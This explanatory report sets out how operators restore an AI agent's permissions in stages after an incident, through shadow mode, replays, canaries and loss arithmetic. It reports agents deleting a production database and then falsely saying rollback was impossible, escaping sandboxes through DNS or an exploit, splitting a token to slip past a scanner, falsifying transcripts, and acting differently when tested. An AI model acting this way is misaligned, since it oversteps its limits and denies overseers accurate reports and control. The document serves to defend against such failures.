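# Restoring an AI agent's permissions in stages after an incident

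## Why permissions are returned in steps, and how a repeat failure is measured

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model decides what to do next and other programs carry out its decisions. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on such systems, describes the usual design as a loop in which the model makes a plan and selects a tool, the tool runs, and the result updates the agent's memory. The loop repeats until the agent reaches its goal or exhausts its budget. An agent can use its tools to edit files, send mail, change a customer's record or pay out money. Nobody approves each step, because the agent is meant to spare people that work.

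A permission is a technical ability to take a kind of action on a resource, such as issuing refunds from one account. It belongs to the layer of credentials, tool definitions and checks around the model, which Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, call the harness. The harness determines whether an action the model proposes is carried out. A plain-language instruction is weaker, because the agent may still be able to do what it forbids. Vanlightly recounts in *Remediation* that an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a user's production database during a code freeze. The user had told it to touch nothing, but its permissions still allowed the deletion.

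The harness also has to check a permission when the agent acts. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) reports scripted tests in which an agent's authority was withdrawn or changed after an earlier approval. A system that relied on the old approval stopped none of the 112 operations that followed, while a system that looked up the current authority before each sensitive operation stopped all 112. Without such a check, an approved task can run to completion even after operators remove a permission.

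When an agent causes harm or acts outside its authority, its operators usually suspend it, fix something, and then have to decide how much to let it do again. Here, an incident means both that event and the cut in permissions that follows. A repeat failure is any further failure after the operators begin restoring permissions.

In an invented example, an online shop's agent issues 2,000 full refunds a day, averaging $50 each. Sometimes the payment service times out, and the agent gets no answer even though the money may well have been sent. Normally 1% of requests time out, but for three days 10% did, and the agent treated each timeout as a failure and paid again. It made 200 double payments a day, worth $10,000, and lost $30,000 in total before someone suspended it. The agent had permission to send a payment but no evidence about whether the earlier one had gone through. This is a real weakness,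 and *Permission to Retry* (Marla and Bhatnagar, 2026), a study of agents that resume interrupted work, treats the permission and the evidence separately.

### Why operators rarely know that the repair worked

Suppose the shop's engineers change the agent to look up the first payment before retrying. The agent goes back to work on an ordinary day, when about 20 requests time out instead of 200. If the repair has failed completely, the shop loses $1,000 that day, a tenth of what it lost on each day of the incident. If the repair works in most cases but fails in a few, the loss may be too small to distinguish from normal accounting differences.

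Patch records for ordinary software give some idea of how often a first repair fails. Qi, Li and Wang (2026), in *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?*, collected 25,113 publicly recorded security flaws in open-source programs and examined the 1,646 that had more than one patch. In 641 of these the first fix was incomplete, and in 119 a fix introduced a new bug. These are small shares of the whole collection, about 2.6% and 0.5%, but they include only the defects that somebody later noticed and recorded.

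Passing the tests does not prove that a repair is correct either. *EviACT* (2026), a study of program repair by AI, manually checked 100 repairs that had passed their tests and found 78 correct. Another 12 merely fitted the tests, for example by hard-coding the expected behaviour, and 10 were impossible to judge. Agents are harder to test than the programs in that study because they assemble their behaviour at run time from model outputs, retrieved text and memory. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no finite set of tests can rule out unsafe behaviour on new inputs.

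Operators may not know everything that needs repair. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) documents a case in which a researcher saw an agent installing software without authority and stopped it after 12 minutes. A second agent with an oversight role later removed the unauthorised package. A forensic review then found 107 unauthorised directories of agent skills and a corrupted registry that was missing 17 original skills. If operators had restored permissions after the first clean-up, the system would still have been damaged.

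Repeat failures come from three sources, and evidence against one of them says little about the others.

A repair can leave the original cause in place. One flaw in Qi and colleagues' collection let an oversized number into a Linux file system. The first patch rejected numbers above a maximum, but the program stored the number in a form that could turn very large values negative, and negative values passed the check. The complete fix came 18 days later. The refund agent would fail in the same way if its new lookup timed out and the agent took the lack of a response to mean that no payment existed.

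A related cause can produce the same harm. For example, the shop might find that a customer who asks for a refund by chat and again by e-mail is refunded twice, even without a timeout.

The repair can do harm. If the changed agent wrongly concludes that a timed-out payment went through, the double payments stop but some customers get nothing. A monitor that counts only double payments would show this as a success.

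Waymo's driverless cars show how long the doubt can last, and the operator's position is much the same as with office software. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the US road-safety regulator dated 10 December, Waymo traced a fault around school buses to an August 2025 software release. The release changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of others, and some cars then determined that they were blocking a stopped school bus and drove on past its flashing lights. Waymo wrote and validated a fix, and rolled it out to all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists further violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and on 12 January.

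The January violation seems to have had a related cause. According to a preliminary report by the US accident investigator NTSB, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped for the bus and asked a remote human assistant whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on. This failure involved a person's wrong answer, whereas the fault described in Waymo's filing was in the car's own reasoning. On 9 November 2026, a year after the rollout, the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents had happened after it, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The lack of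 citations may well mean that the fix is working, though the period also includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

There is little reason to expect a repeat failure to be milder than the original. *Mining Root Cause Knowledge from Cloud Service Incident Investigations for AIOps* (2022), which draws on more than 2,000 investigations of cloud-computing failures, found that repeated incidents were about as severe as new ones. *Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents* (2023) found that 93.8% of the recurring incidents it studied reappeared within 20 days. Neither study concerns AI agents, and the 93.8% excludes incidents that never recurred.

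### Restoring everything, restoring nothing, and restoring in stages

The argument for restoring all of an agent's permissions right after the fix is that waiting also does harm. While the agent is suspended, people do its work more slowly or nobody does it; at the shop, 2,000 customers a day wait for their money. When the cause is clear, the fix is small and any harm would be easy to correct, a cautious return can do more harm than the failure it is meant to prevent. Waymo made a stronger version of this argument when it told Fox 7 Austin that its cars have 12 times fewer crashes with injuries to pedestrians than human benchmarks. The figure is the company's own, but if it is right, taking the cars off the road could increase the total harm.

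The argument is weak because an overall safety record does not show whether a particular fault is gone. The Austin school district had counted 24 Waymo violations by mid-January, against more than 7,000 by all vehicles, and its assistant police chief acknowledged that Waymo's share was small. He added that about 98% of those cited in the first semester did not receive a second citation. Comparing them with Waymo is rough, since one company answers for a whole fleet. But the cars run the same software, so a fault in one is likely to be in all of them until engineers change the code. Copies of an AI agent share faults in the same way.

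Permanently withdrawing a permission ensures that the agent cannot misuse it. This is a sound choice when another failure would be intolerable, or when no practical test could show that the repair worked. Vanlightly describes an agent, Google's Gemini CLI, that tried to create a folder, assumed the failed command had worked, and then moved a user's files one by one into the nonexistent folder, destroying them. He doubts that he would let an agent so mistaken about the state of the files even attempt to clean up.

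However, withdrawal does not eliminate the harm, because whoever takes over the work also makes mistakes. Human drivers committed nearly all of Austin's violations. In *ARC-2*, a proposal for governing autonomous robots, Eide and Holt (2026) argue that operators who know any suspension is final have a reason to avoid detection instead of correcting the fault. They offer no data, but the argument is plausible wherever the operator is also the one who reports the incident. Operators can also decide on each permission separately. For example, a shop can restore an agent's ability to issue refunds but never its ability to delete customer accounts.

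While it remains uncertain whether a repair worked, returning permissions in stages limits the harm the agent can do if it didn't. A stage is a fixed set of permissions, limits and monitoring under which the agent runs until the next decision. Eide and Holt propose that people first confirm every consequential output, then supervise a trial, and restore authority only after an audit of the cause and the remedy. An agent whose authorisation has been revoked outright must also pass certification again. They deliberately make authority harder to extend than to reduce, with measured thresholds triggering automatic reductions but human review required for any extension. *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026) applies the same rule to office agents, making each promotion reversible and limiting the damage it could do. The reasoning is that some delay from giving an agent too little authority is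 better than risking irreversible harm by giving it too much.

The Austin school district asked for a partial restriction, close to one stage of a staged return. According to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, it demanded that the cars stay off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until Waymo could guarantee compliance. This would have prevented most encounters with school buses while keeping most of the day's service running. Waymo disagreed. It had released its software in increments but had not restricted the cars' permission to drive around school buses.

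There is little direct evidence that restoring permissions in stages works for AI agents. Eide and Holt state that nobody has validated their scheme empirically. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents about agents and found that only two clearly described recovery. The argument for stages is therefore based more on arithmetic than on observed results.

### Expected loss and worst-case loss

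The arithmetic starts from the average harm if the agent fails at an assumed rate:

Expected loss = actions per hour × share of work exposed × error rate × harm per error × hours to stop

The share of work exposed is the fraction of all work that the agent handles with real effect. The hours to stop run from the first wrong action until no further action can take effect, including the time before anyone notices. Dehghantanha proposes two closely related measures for agent security, the Unsafe Action Rate and the Time-to-Contain.

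The refund agent handles 2,000 refunds a day, or about 83 an hour. The incident's $30,000 loss is the product of that hourly rate, the share of work exposed (100%), the error rate (10%), the loss per error ($50) and the time taken to stop the agent (72 hours). Because these factors multiply, two moderate changes can greatly reduce the loss. If the agent returns with 5% of the work and a control that stops it within four hours, the expected loss is about $83, even if the repair has failed completely and the payment service has problems again.

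The smaller the agent's share of refunds, the longer operators take to learn whether the repair works. At 5%, the agent handles 100 refunds a day, and about one of them times out on an ordinary day, so a day without a double payment is almost no evidence that the repair works. If the stages are very small, operators can follow the plan for weeks and learn very little.

The error rate is also the factor that operators know least about after an incident. Worst-case loss leaves it out by assuming that every action is wrong and does the most harm the permissions allow. The remaining factors must then be enforced limits, because a misbehaving agent may exceed its usual pace of 83 refunds an hour. If all 2,000 refunds in a day were wrong at $50 each, the shop would lose $100,000. Unless something outside the agent caps the size and number of refunds, the loss could be larger, limited only by the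 money in the account.

The repair is meant to lower the error rate. Returning permissions in stages mainly affects the other factors, so it still helps if the repair has failed.

| Mechanism | What it does | Factor it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Lets the agent propose actions that never take effect | Share of work exposed, to zero |
| Canary deployment | Gives the agent a small part of the real work | Share of work exposed |
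| Domain-scoped permissions | Close off resources and kinds of action | Harm per error, and the most harmful permitted action |
| Spending and action limits | Cap amounts, numbers and rates | Actions per hour and harm per error |
| Circuit breaker | Blocks further actions when a measured condition occurs | Hours to stop |
| Automatic rollback | Brings back earlier permissions, an earlier version or earlier data | Hours to stop, and harm per error where the effect is reversible |

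This scheme does not work for irreversible harm, because an average loss does not show whether the damage can be undone. An action with one chance in 100,000 of destroying records worth $5 million has an expected loss of $50, the same as a double refund of $50 that is certain to happen. The shop can ask a customer to return $50, but it cannot recover records that have no copy or undo a stranger's reading of a confidential e-mail. Stopping the agent faster does not help when the first action does all the damage, and giving it a smaller share of the work makes that action less likely but no less severe.

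Operators have to identify the irreversible actions before the first stage and either withhold them or put a check before each one. Shi and DiFranzo point out that a checkpoint after a payment, message or record change comes too late to be consent. To decide which actions are irreversible, operators need a tested backup, because the agent's own claims are poor evidence. After the Replit agent deleted the database, it told the user that a rollback was impossible. Vanlightly reports that the user tried one anyway and got his data back.

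## Shadow mode: running the agent without letting it act

In shadow mode, the agent receives the same requests as the people or system now doing its job and works out what it would do, but its actions don't take effect. At the shop, staff would keep paying refunds by hand while the repaired agent's proposed refunds went into a log. Because the agent's proposals aren't carried out, the shop can send it copies of all its daily requests instead of a small share.

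Several other arrangements look similar but test different things.

| Arrangement | What the agent works on | What happens to its actions |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Live cases as they arrive | They go into a log while the existing process acts |
| Replay | Recorded past cases | They go into a log, and the real outcome is already known |
| Simulation | An artificial environment | They change the artificial environment, which responds |
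| Dry run | A single command on a real system | The tool reports what the command would do |
| Human approval | Live cases | They take effect once a person agrees |

Human approval is both the easiest and the most dangerous thing to confuse with shadow mode. *From Control to Foresight* (2026) describes a version in which a person can approve, change or override each action before the agent carries it out. If the reviewer approves a wrong refund, the agent pays it. The paper also proposes that the agent show the reviewer several possible futures before anyone commits to one. But the agent produces those previews, so if it misunderstands the payment service, it will probably misjudge the service's behaviour in them too.

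Shadow mode comes from software testing. Engineers who lack a full specification of a program's correct output can run it beside an independently written version and investigate wherever the two differ. Carmakers applied the same idea to driving. In October 2016 Tesla announced that its new cars would run self-driving software in the background to learn when the software might have avoided or caused accidents (Chapman, 2016, *Tesla to build self-driving tech into all cars*). In a letter quoted by Automotive Testing Technology International, Tesla said that the features run "without actuating vehicle controls" and that it compares them with how people drive.

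### Copying, intercepting and comparing

The first step is to copy the inputs as they stood when the request arrived. If the refund agent reads an order record ten minutes late, staff may already have marked the order as refunded. The agent will then correctly decline to pay, but for a reason it would not have had if it were handling the request alone.

In shadow mode, the agent plans and calls its tools as usual. An interceptor, a program in the harness between the agent and its tools, lets harmless reads through and blocks every call that would have an effect. For each blocked call, it records the tool, the amount, the recipient and the time, along with the information the agent had when it made the call. Later, another program matches each blocked call with what the staff did.

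The agent will sometimes disagree with staff even when nothing is wrong, because agents often give different answers when they repeat the same task. *Making Agents More Consistent* ran 42 tasks three times each and found that agents gave conflicting answers on 38% to 74% of them, depending on the model. The paper's solution is to require an exact match on consequential actions and allow some variation in the steps leading up to them. The amount allowed is based on how much the existing system varies when it repeats the same case.

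The comparison also has to include the values the agent passes to its tools. For refunds, the amount and the recipient matter more than the order of the steps. The paper's check records which tools an agent calls but discards those values, so a refund of $500 instead of $50 would pass. In the paper's tests, a fast script sometimes handled tasks that it should have left to the slower agent, and the check could not detect 11 of 13 such errors at any strictness setting.

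Someone has to sort the disagreements between the agent and staff by severity. If the agent declines a refund that staff paid, the customer would have had to wait. If it proposes paying the refund twice, the shop would have lost $50. If it proposes deleting the customer's account, the trial should stop until engineers can explain why. Staff make mistakes too, so a reviewer needs to check who was right. When the agent and staff make the same mistake, the comparison won't reveal it.

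### Why interception has to be complete

Shadow mode prevents all direct harm only if the interceptor catches every call that has an effect. Otherwise, the agent can do as much harm as the missed calls allow.

An interceptor that blocks writes but allows all reads isn't enough, because many reads also change something. Opening an e-mail can mark it as read, so the employee who should answer it never notices it. Following a link can confirm a subscription or use up a one-time password reset. A request for a web page can send a customer's details to a stranger's server as part of the URL. Looking up a website's IP address, which is called a DNS query, also sends a message to another computer. In September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI used DNS queries to reach the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*.

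Web forms cause similar trouble. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) describes how Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model submitted a false tip through a real form. The tip landed in spam and never reached the police.

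Telling an agent that it is in a test does not protect real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four evaluations in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of these incidents. It found the fourth, from January, only after discovering that the search had missed a set of transcripts. A shadow environment can therefore be connected to outside systems for months without the operator knowing.

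A more capable agent may also find gaps that an earlier one did not. During an internal test, an OpenAI model was told to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat system, but the benchmark's instructions asked for a public submission on the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it, and then made the submission, whereas earlier models had given up.

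After models it was testing acted against real people, Britain's AI Security Institute concluded that an evaluation environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected (AISI, 2026). In shadow mode, this means the interceptor should block every call by default and allow only those that engineers have examined and found harmless. The shadow agent should also have no credentials that can move money, so that a payment call still fails if the interceptor misses it. Neither measure protects confidentiality, because the agent still reads real customer records.

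### The world does not respond to a shadow action

The main weakness of shadow mode is that an intercepted action changes nothing. If driving software would have braked but the driver did not, the next camera image comes from a car still moving at full speed, so shadow mode can't test how the software responds to the results of its own braking.

Agents have the same problem at every step after the first. Suppose an agent would ask a customer for an order number, but the employee on the case asks for a photograph of the damage. The customer sends the photograph, and from then on the agent is responding to a conversation that it would not have had.

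If an agent has an independent 2% chance of departing from the staff's course at each step, its chance of still being on that course after 50 steps is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. In the other 64% of tasks, some of the later steps have no real outcome to compare against. Shadow mode therefore works well for a single decision, such as whether to grant a refund, and much less well for a long coding task.

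Operators can stop each case at the first intercepted action, which leaves everything afterwards untested, or have the interceptor return an invented result so that the agent continues. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a version of the second approach for recorded coding sessions. A second language model simulates the tools' responses from a snapshot of the code and the original calls, so the agent can continue even if it makes a call that wasn't in the original session.

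Work on chatbots partly shows how far such invented responses can be trusted. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real conversations with an older OpenAI model, cut them off at a user's message and had a newer model write the next reply. They used these replies to forecast how often the newer model would misbehave after release. Forecast and actual rates matched fairly well overall, with a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But the method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies of one kind of misbehaviour, which they call calculator hacking, and the actual rate was 35.2.

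Most of that error, about 21-fold, came from differences between the test environment and the real one, including tools that behaved differently in production. Williams and colleagues estimate that their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold with a perfect copy of the environment. The test covered one reply at a time, so errors may well be larger for an agent that takes 50 steps.

### How shadow mode can miss the double payments

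Shadow mode can't reproduce the refund agent's original fault, paying again after a timeout, because no request reaches the payment service and so none can time out. The interceptor catches the proposed payment and immediately returns "paid", and the agent closes the case.

The shop could run the agent in shadow mode for a month, on 60,000 requests, and log no double payments even if the engineers had forgotten to install the repair. The agent would never have encountered a timeout, so the clean cases would not be evidence about timeouts, however many the operators required.

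To test the repair, the interceptor has to simulate the fault. It needs its own ledger of the payments the agent proposes, so that later lookups return consistent answers. It withholds its response to 10% of payment requests, as happened during the incident. It records half of these payments in the ledger, as if the money had gone out and only the confirmation had been lost, and leaves out the other half.

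After a timeout, the agent should look up the payment and try again only if it is missing. An agent that still treats every timeout as a failure will pay twice in the half of the cases where the payment went through. If it has overcorrected and assumes that every timed-out payment succeeded, it will leave customers unpaid in the other half. With 2,000 requests a day there are 200 simulated timeouts, so a repair that has failed completely would produce about 100 double payments in the log on the first day, without moving any money.

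Engineers should also make some lookups time out. When a lookup times out, the correct action is to stop and hand the case to a person, because the agent cannot confirm whether the customer has the money.

Simulated faults cover only the failures somebody thought to simulate. The case where a customer requests the same refund by chat and again by e-mail needs a separate test, in which both requests arrive before the first payment appears in the order record. Ordinary shadow running could easily fail to show that the agent would pay twice, because staff may have paid and recorded the first refund by the time the agent reads the second request.

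### OpenAI's two replay tests

Replay starts from cases known to have gone wrong, so it is a natural first test of a repair. OpenAI published two such tests in 2026, and both mainly concerned its monitoring.

The first involved the long-running model that had made the GitHub submission. In another case, a scanner had blocked the model from using an authentication token, so the model split the token in two, disguised the pieces and put them back together when the program ran. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so OpenAI built a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. OpenAI then reconstructed a small set of internal environments in which the model had misbehaved and reran the model with the new safeguards.

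In its July account, OpenAI says the safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged all the missed ones to be low severity. The result contributed to its decision to restore limited internal access after a pause. OpenAI does not give the number of cases or the share caught. It notes that the reruns were not exact, because the model's choices vary and the reconstructions were imperfect. If the model happened to behave well in a rerun, the monitor had no unwanted action to catch, so that case did not test it.

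The severity ratings are also open to question. One missed action, rated low, was a command to kill every process the model was allowed to kill on the machine it was using. The command did no harm because it timed out and never ran, but an operator reading a shadow log has no outcomes to look at and must rate each action by what it would have done. The low rating may still be fair if nothing important was running on the machine, which OpenAI does not discuss.

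The second test used records from a much more serious incident. In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations escaped their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI had not switched on its misbehaviour monitors for those evaluations. It later expanded its monitoring, ran the recorded activity through the new system and published the result on 29 October in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). In this replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the first escape and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

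This tested only the monitor, because the agents' actions were already recorded and could not change in response to it. OpenAI ran the test itself, and Diario TI notes that no independent validation has appeared. OpenAI had also expanded the system in response to this incident, so success here is weaker evidence that the system works than success on an unfamiliar incident would be.

The record may be unreliable in places. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident and found that the agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated (cited in Henry, 2026, *Unread, Not Unreadable*). The changes were small, but METR could not rule out that it had missed others that were harder to detect.

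Henry also quotes an earlier claim by OpenAI that the monitoring it already used elsewhere would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. If both claims are right, most of the benefit would have come from switching on the existing monitors, and the later improvements would have added comparatively little in this case.

An alert stops nothing until someone acts on it. OpenAI believes its staff would have had time to intervene, and 30 hours is a wide margin, but a replay cannot test how people respond. The DNS incident in September is better evidence of that because it happened live. The Tribune reports that the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. For the most sensitive work, however, the reviewing model checks an agent at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work, according to NDTV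 Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. A long turn could therefore delay an alert, and OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

### Whether agents behave differently when they recognise a test

A clean shadow log is weaker evidence if the agent can tell that its actions have no effect. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced evaluation results. The usual fear is that a model will behave well during a test and worse afterwards.

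The best recent comparison is *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), which measured whether six models respect warnings that they come across during a task. All six did worse in a safety test than in similar situations from real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). In their written reasoning, the models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

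The models' beliefs about what was being tested seem to explain much of the gap. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it guessed that the aim was to resist malicious instructions planted in the material, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because it mistook the genuine warning for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen then found that telling the models there was a test made no significant difference, but that naming the right or wrong objective shifted the results strongly in opposite directions.

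The study covered only six models, and its test cases only approximately matched real ones. Still, it is a reason for operators not to assume that a shadow result errs in a known direction. OpenAI also reports that models that did better in the test tended to do better in real use. The shop could therefore learn something by running the old and repaired versions of its agent through the same simulated timeouts and comparing their error rates, even if neither rate carries over exactly to live work.

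Shadow mode uses real requests, which should make it harder for the agent to recognise as a test. When Williams and colleagues tested models on real conversations, the models identified them as tests about as rarely as they did in live use, and far less often than in conventional evaluations. If the agent uses tools, the simulated tool responses are most likely to reveal the test. OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in these responses can do so even when the task comes from real use, and that newer models are better at noticing them.

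The refund agent might notice that every payment now clears in two milliseconds, or that the confirmation numbers have the wrong format. Engineers can copy the delays and error messages from the logs of the original incident. They can also compare how often the agent's reasoning mentions a test in shadow mode with how often it did in live work before the suspension. If the rate is 40% in shadow cases and was 5% in live ones, they should make the simulation more realistic before they rely on the log.

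## Canary deployment: a small share of real work first

Shadow mode can show that the agent proposes sensible refunds, but not what happens when they are paid. In a canary deployment, operators give a changed system a small share of the real work for a limited time, handle the rest as before, and compare the results before deciding whether to give the system more. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's guidance on running large online services, calls the small share the canary and the remainder the control.

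At the shop, the agent would pay 5% of refunds while staff kept paying the rest. The payment service, the bank and the customers would respond to what the agent did, and its mistakes would cost real money.

An A/B test splits work into two groups in the same way, and Google describes canarying as effectively a form of A/B testing. But product teams usually run an A/B test to find out which of two acceptable versions is better, so they need enough cases to detect a small difference, such as a 2% rise in customer satisfaction. The shop would run a canary to catch serious damage, such as the agent paying people twice. According to Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?*, a canary's sample is too small for subtle comparisons but large enough to detect a fivefold rise in crashes, and the canary usually lasts between a few hours and a day.

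A volunteer trial differs from a canary deployment because the participants choose to join. Customers who sign up to try a new refund assistant are probably comfortable with software and may forgive the assistant's mistakes, so it may work well for them but still fail for a customer angry enough to send three e-mails about one parcel. An advantage of volunteers is that they have agreed to the risk, while customers in a canary usually don't know they are in one. The shop could reasonably start with volunteers, but it would still need a canary afterwards.

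### Running the comparison

Operators should fix the canary's size, duration and metrics before it starts, so that they can't adjust the rules to suit a disappointing result. Google advises making the canary large and long enough to represent the full deployment, including the busy hours, because some defects appear only under heavy load. Google also strongly advises running one canary at a time. If a shop replaced its payment software in the same week as it ran a canary for its agent, nobody could tell which change had caused a rise in complaints.

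In an ordinary software release, the control is the old version. After an incident, the old version is the one that failed, so the control is whatever replaced it. At the shop, that is staff paying refunds by hand. The comparison is rougher because people work more slowly and make different mistakes, but the shop can still compare duplicate payments, unpaid refunds and complaints per 1,000 requests.

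Both groups have to work on the same days. Google warns against replacing the whole system and comparing the results with an earlier period, because time is one of the biggest sources of change. If the shop restored the agent fully after a week with ten times the usual timeouts, a repair that did nothing could look like a 90% improvement.

Operators also need to measure the canary separately. In Google's example, a canary with 5% of the traffic fails on 20% of its requests, which raises the error rate of the whole service by only 1 percentage point. At the shop, a failed repair on a bad day would produce 10 double payments, which is 0.5% of all 2,000 refunds but 10% of the refunds in the canary.

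Google automates much of this work with a system that evaluates hundreds of thousands of changes a day (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018, *Canary Analysis Service*). The system runs a set of checks on each canary and its control, such as whether the canary crashes significantly more often, and fails the canary if any check fails. Davidovič and Beyer recommend using a few good metrics rather than many weak ones.

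Their system tests whether the canary is meaningfully worse than the control, not whether either is healthy. This isn't enough for refunds. If a fault in the payment service duplicated every refund, the staff's refunds would be duplicated too, and the canary would pass the comparison. Davidovič and Beyer also report that relative comparisons work very badly for a quantity that is normally zero, and the number of double payments is normally close to zero. The shop therefore also needs an absolute rule, such as investigating every confirmed double payment.

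Repeated retries can also make automated comparison unreliable. Google's system learns what normal behaviour looks like from past releases, so if engineers keep retrying a release with a dangerous anomaly, the system eventually accepts it. An agent that fails its canary after an incident should therefore go back for further repair before it is tested again.

### Choosing the unit of exposure

The unit of exposure is whatever operators assign as a whole to either the agent or the control. Splitting by request is simplest, and it works if requests don't affect each other. In Google's example of how it fails, the canary's answer to a client's first request changes what the client asks next, and that second request goes to the control.

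Suppose again that a customer asks for the same refund by chat and by e-mail. If the shop gives each request a 5% chance of going to the agent, the agent receives both only 0.25% of the time. In another 9.5% of cases, the agent handles one request and staff handle the other. If both pay, it is unclear whether the agent or the staff made the error. These mixed cases won't exist once the agent does all the work. If the shop instead assigns 5% of customers to the agent, with all their requests, it avoids mixed cases and the agent receives both requests 5% of the time, which is 20 times as often.

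The right unit depends on what the agent's tasks have in common.

| Unit | When it suits an agent | What can still cross between the groups |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Each job stands alone, such as summarising a document | Files or memory that several tasks use |
| Customer | One person comes back with related requests | A card that two customers share |
| Account | Several people work on the same records or balance | A supplier that serves many accounts |
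| Recipient | The agent sends messages or money to outsiders | Messages that recipients forward |

A small share of tasks can still fall heavily on one recipient, which is easy to overlook. A purchasing agent given 5% of a company's tasks might write to the same supplier in half of them, and that supplier would experience something much closer to a full deployment.

The harness has to assign the cases, because an agent that could choose its own might avoid the hard ones. The harness can compute a number from 0 to 99 from each customer's identifier and send customers with a number below 5 to the agent. Each customer then stays in the same group.

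If several agents work on a case in turn, they should all belong to the same group. Google gives this advice for data pipelines, where a job may return to a shared pool after each stage and go to a different worker. A refund that the repaired agent approves and an older agent pays isn't a clean test of either agent.

Larger units give operators less independent evidence. If one business customer submits 40 of the day's 100 refunds, those 40 will probably resemble each other, and a fault that affects only other customers could easily go unnoticed.

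### What a 5% canary costs and what it can reveal

The refund agent handles 100 refunds a day when it gets 5% of the work. If the repair has failed completely and the payment service times out on 10% of requests again, the agent makes 10 double payments and the shop loses $500 that day, instead of the $10,000 it would lose at full volume. On an ordinary day, with about one timeout, the shop loses about $50. These are expected losses; if all 100 refunds were wrong at $50 each, the shop would lose $5,000.

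The shop can find out sooner whether the original fault remains by having the harness withhold the payment service's confirmation for ten canary refunds a day. If the repair has failed and the agent pays each of these refunds a second time, the test costs the shop $500 a day. Unlike the simulated timeouts in shadow mode, this test uses the real payment records.

Rare faults are harder to find. Suppose the agent makes some other serious error on one request in 10,000. If the canary handles 700 requests a week, the chance that the error occurs at least once is only about 7% in one week (1 − 0.9999⁷⁰⁰) and about 24% in four weeks. At full volume, the same error would occur about every five days.

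A week without errors is good evidence against a fault that affects one request in 20, but almost no evidence against one that affects one in 10,000. Operators should demand more evidence before expanding the canary when each error could do more harm.

Companies that use canaries report large benefits. In *Canary analysis*, Davidovich and Chamley cite an estimate by the navigation app Waze that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, including most of those that users would notice. Davidovič and Beyer write that Google's system has probably prevented hundreds of serious outages, and that groups that don't use it have noticeably more of them. Both accounts come from people close to the systems, and groups that adopt such tools may be more careful anyway. By Waze's estimate, canaries would also fail to prevent most incidents. Even when a canary detects a problem,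 people may not act on it, and engineers at Google have ignored a failed result and released the broken version.

### When 5% of the work can do more than 5% of the harm

The $500 figure assumes that harm grows in proportion to the agent's work, stays with the canary's customers and appears before the canary ends.

Giving the agent a small share of the work doesn't limit harm proportionally when one action can harm everybody. If the refund agent can edit the shop's refund policy or export its customer database, one bad task can affect all customers. Google notes that its calculation covers lost availability and not incidents such as data leaks. As with irreversible actions, operators have to withhold the permission or check each use of it.

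Shared memory can spread an error outside the canary. For example, the repaired agent might write "refund failed, pay again" in a customer's record after a timeout. An employee reads the note and pays the refund again. The double payment appears in the control group, so the canary looks no worse than the control. Giving the canary its own memory prevents some of this, but both groups need the same customer records.

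Memory that only agents read can also lead operators to underestimate how much harm a fault will do at full volume. Google's *Testing for Reliability* calls a fault first-order if it breaks the request that triggers it, and second-order if that request damages data that a later request may read. Google considers most bugs first-order, with harm that grows in proportion to traffic. But if one agent task must damage the data and another must read it, harm grows roughly with the square of the agent's share of the work. Expanding that share from 5% to 100% multiplies the work by 20 and the harm by about 400. A fault that costs $5 a day in the canary would then cost about $2,000 a day at full volume, rather than the $100 operators would expect.

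Operators can estimate the order while they expand the canary. Suppose its traffic grows by a factor of *e*, about 2.7, every K days. A fault of order U then produces reports at a rate R that grows as traffic to the power U. Adding up the reports so far gives a total C = R × K / U, so

U = R × K / C

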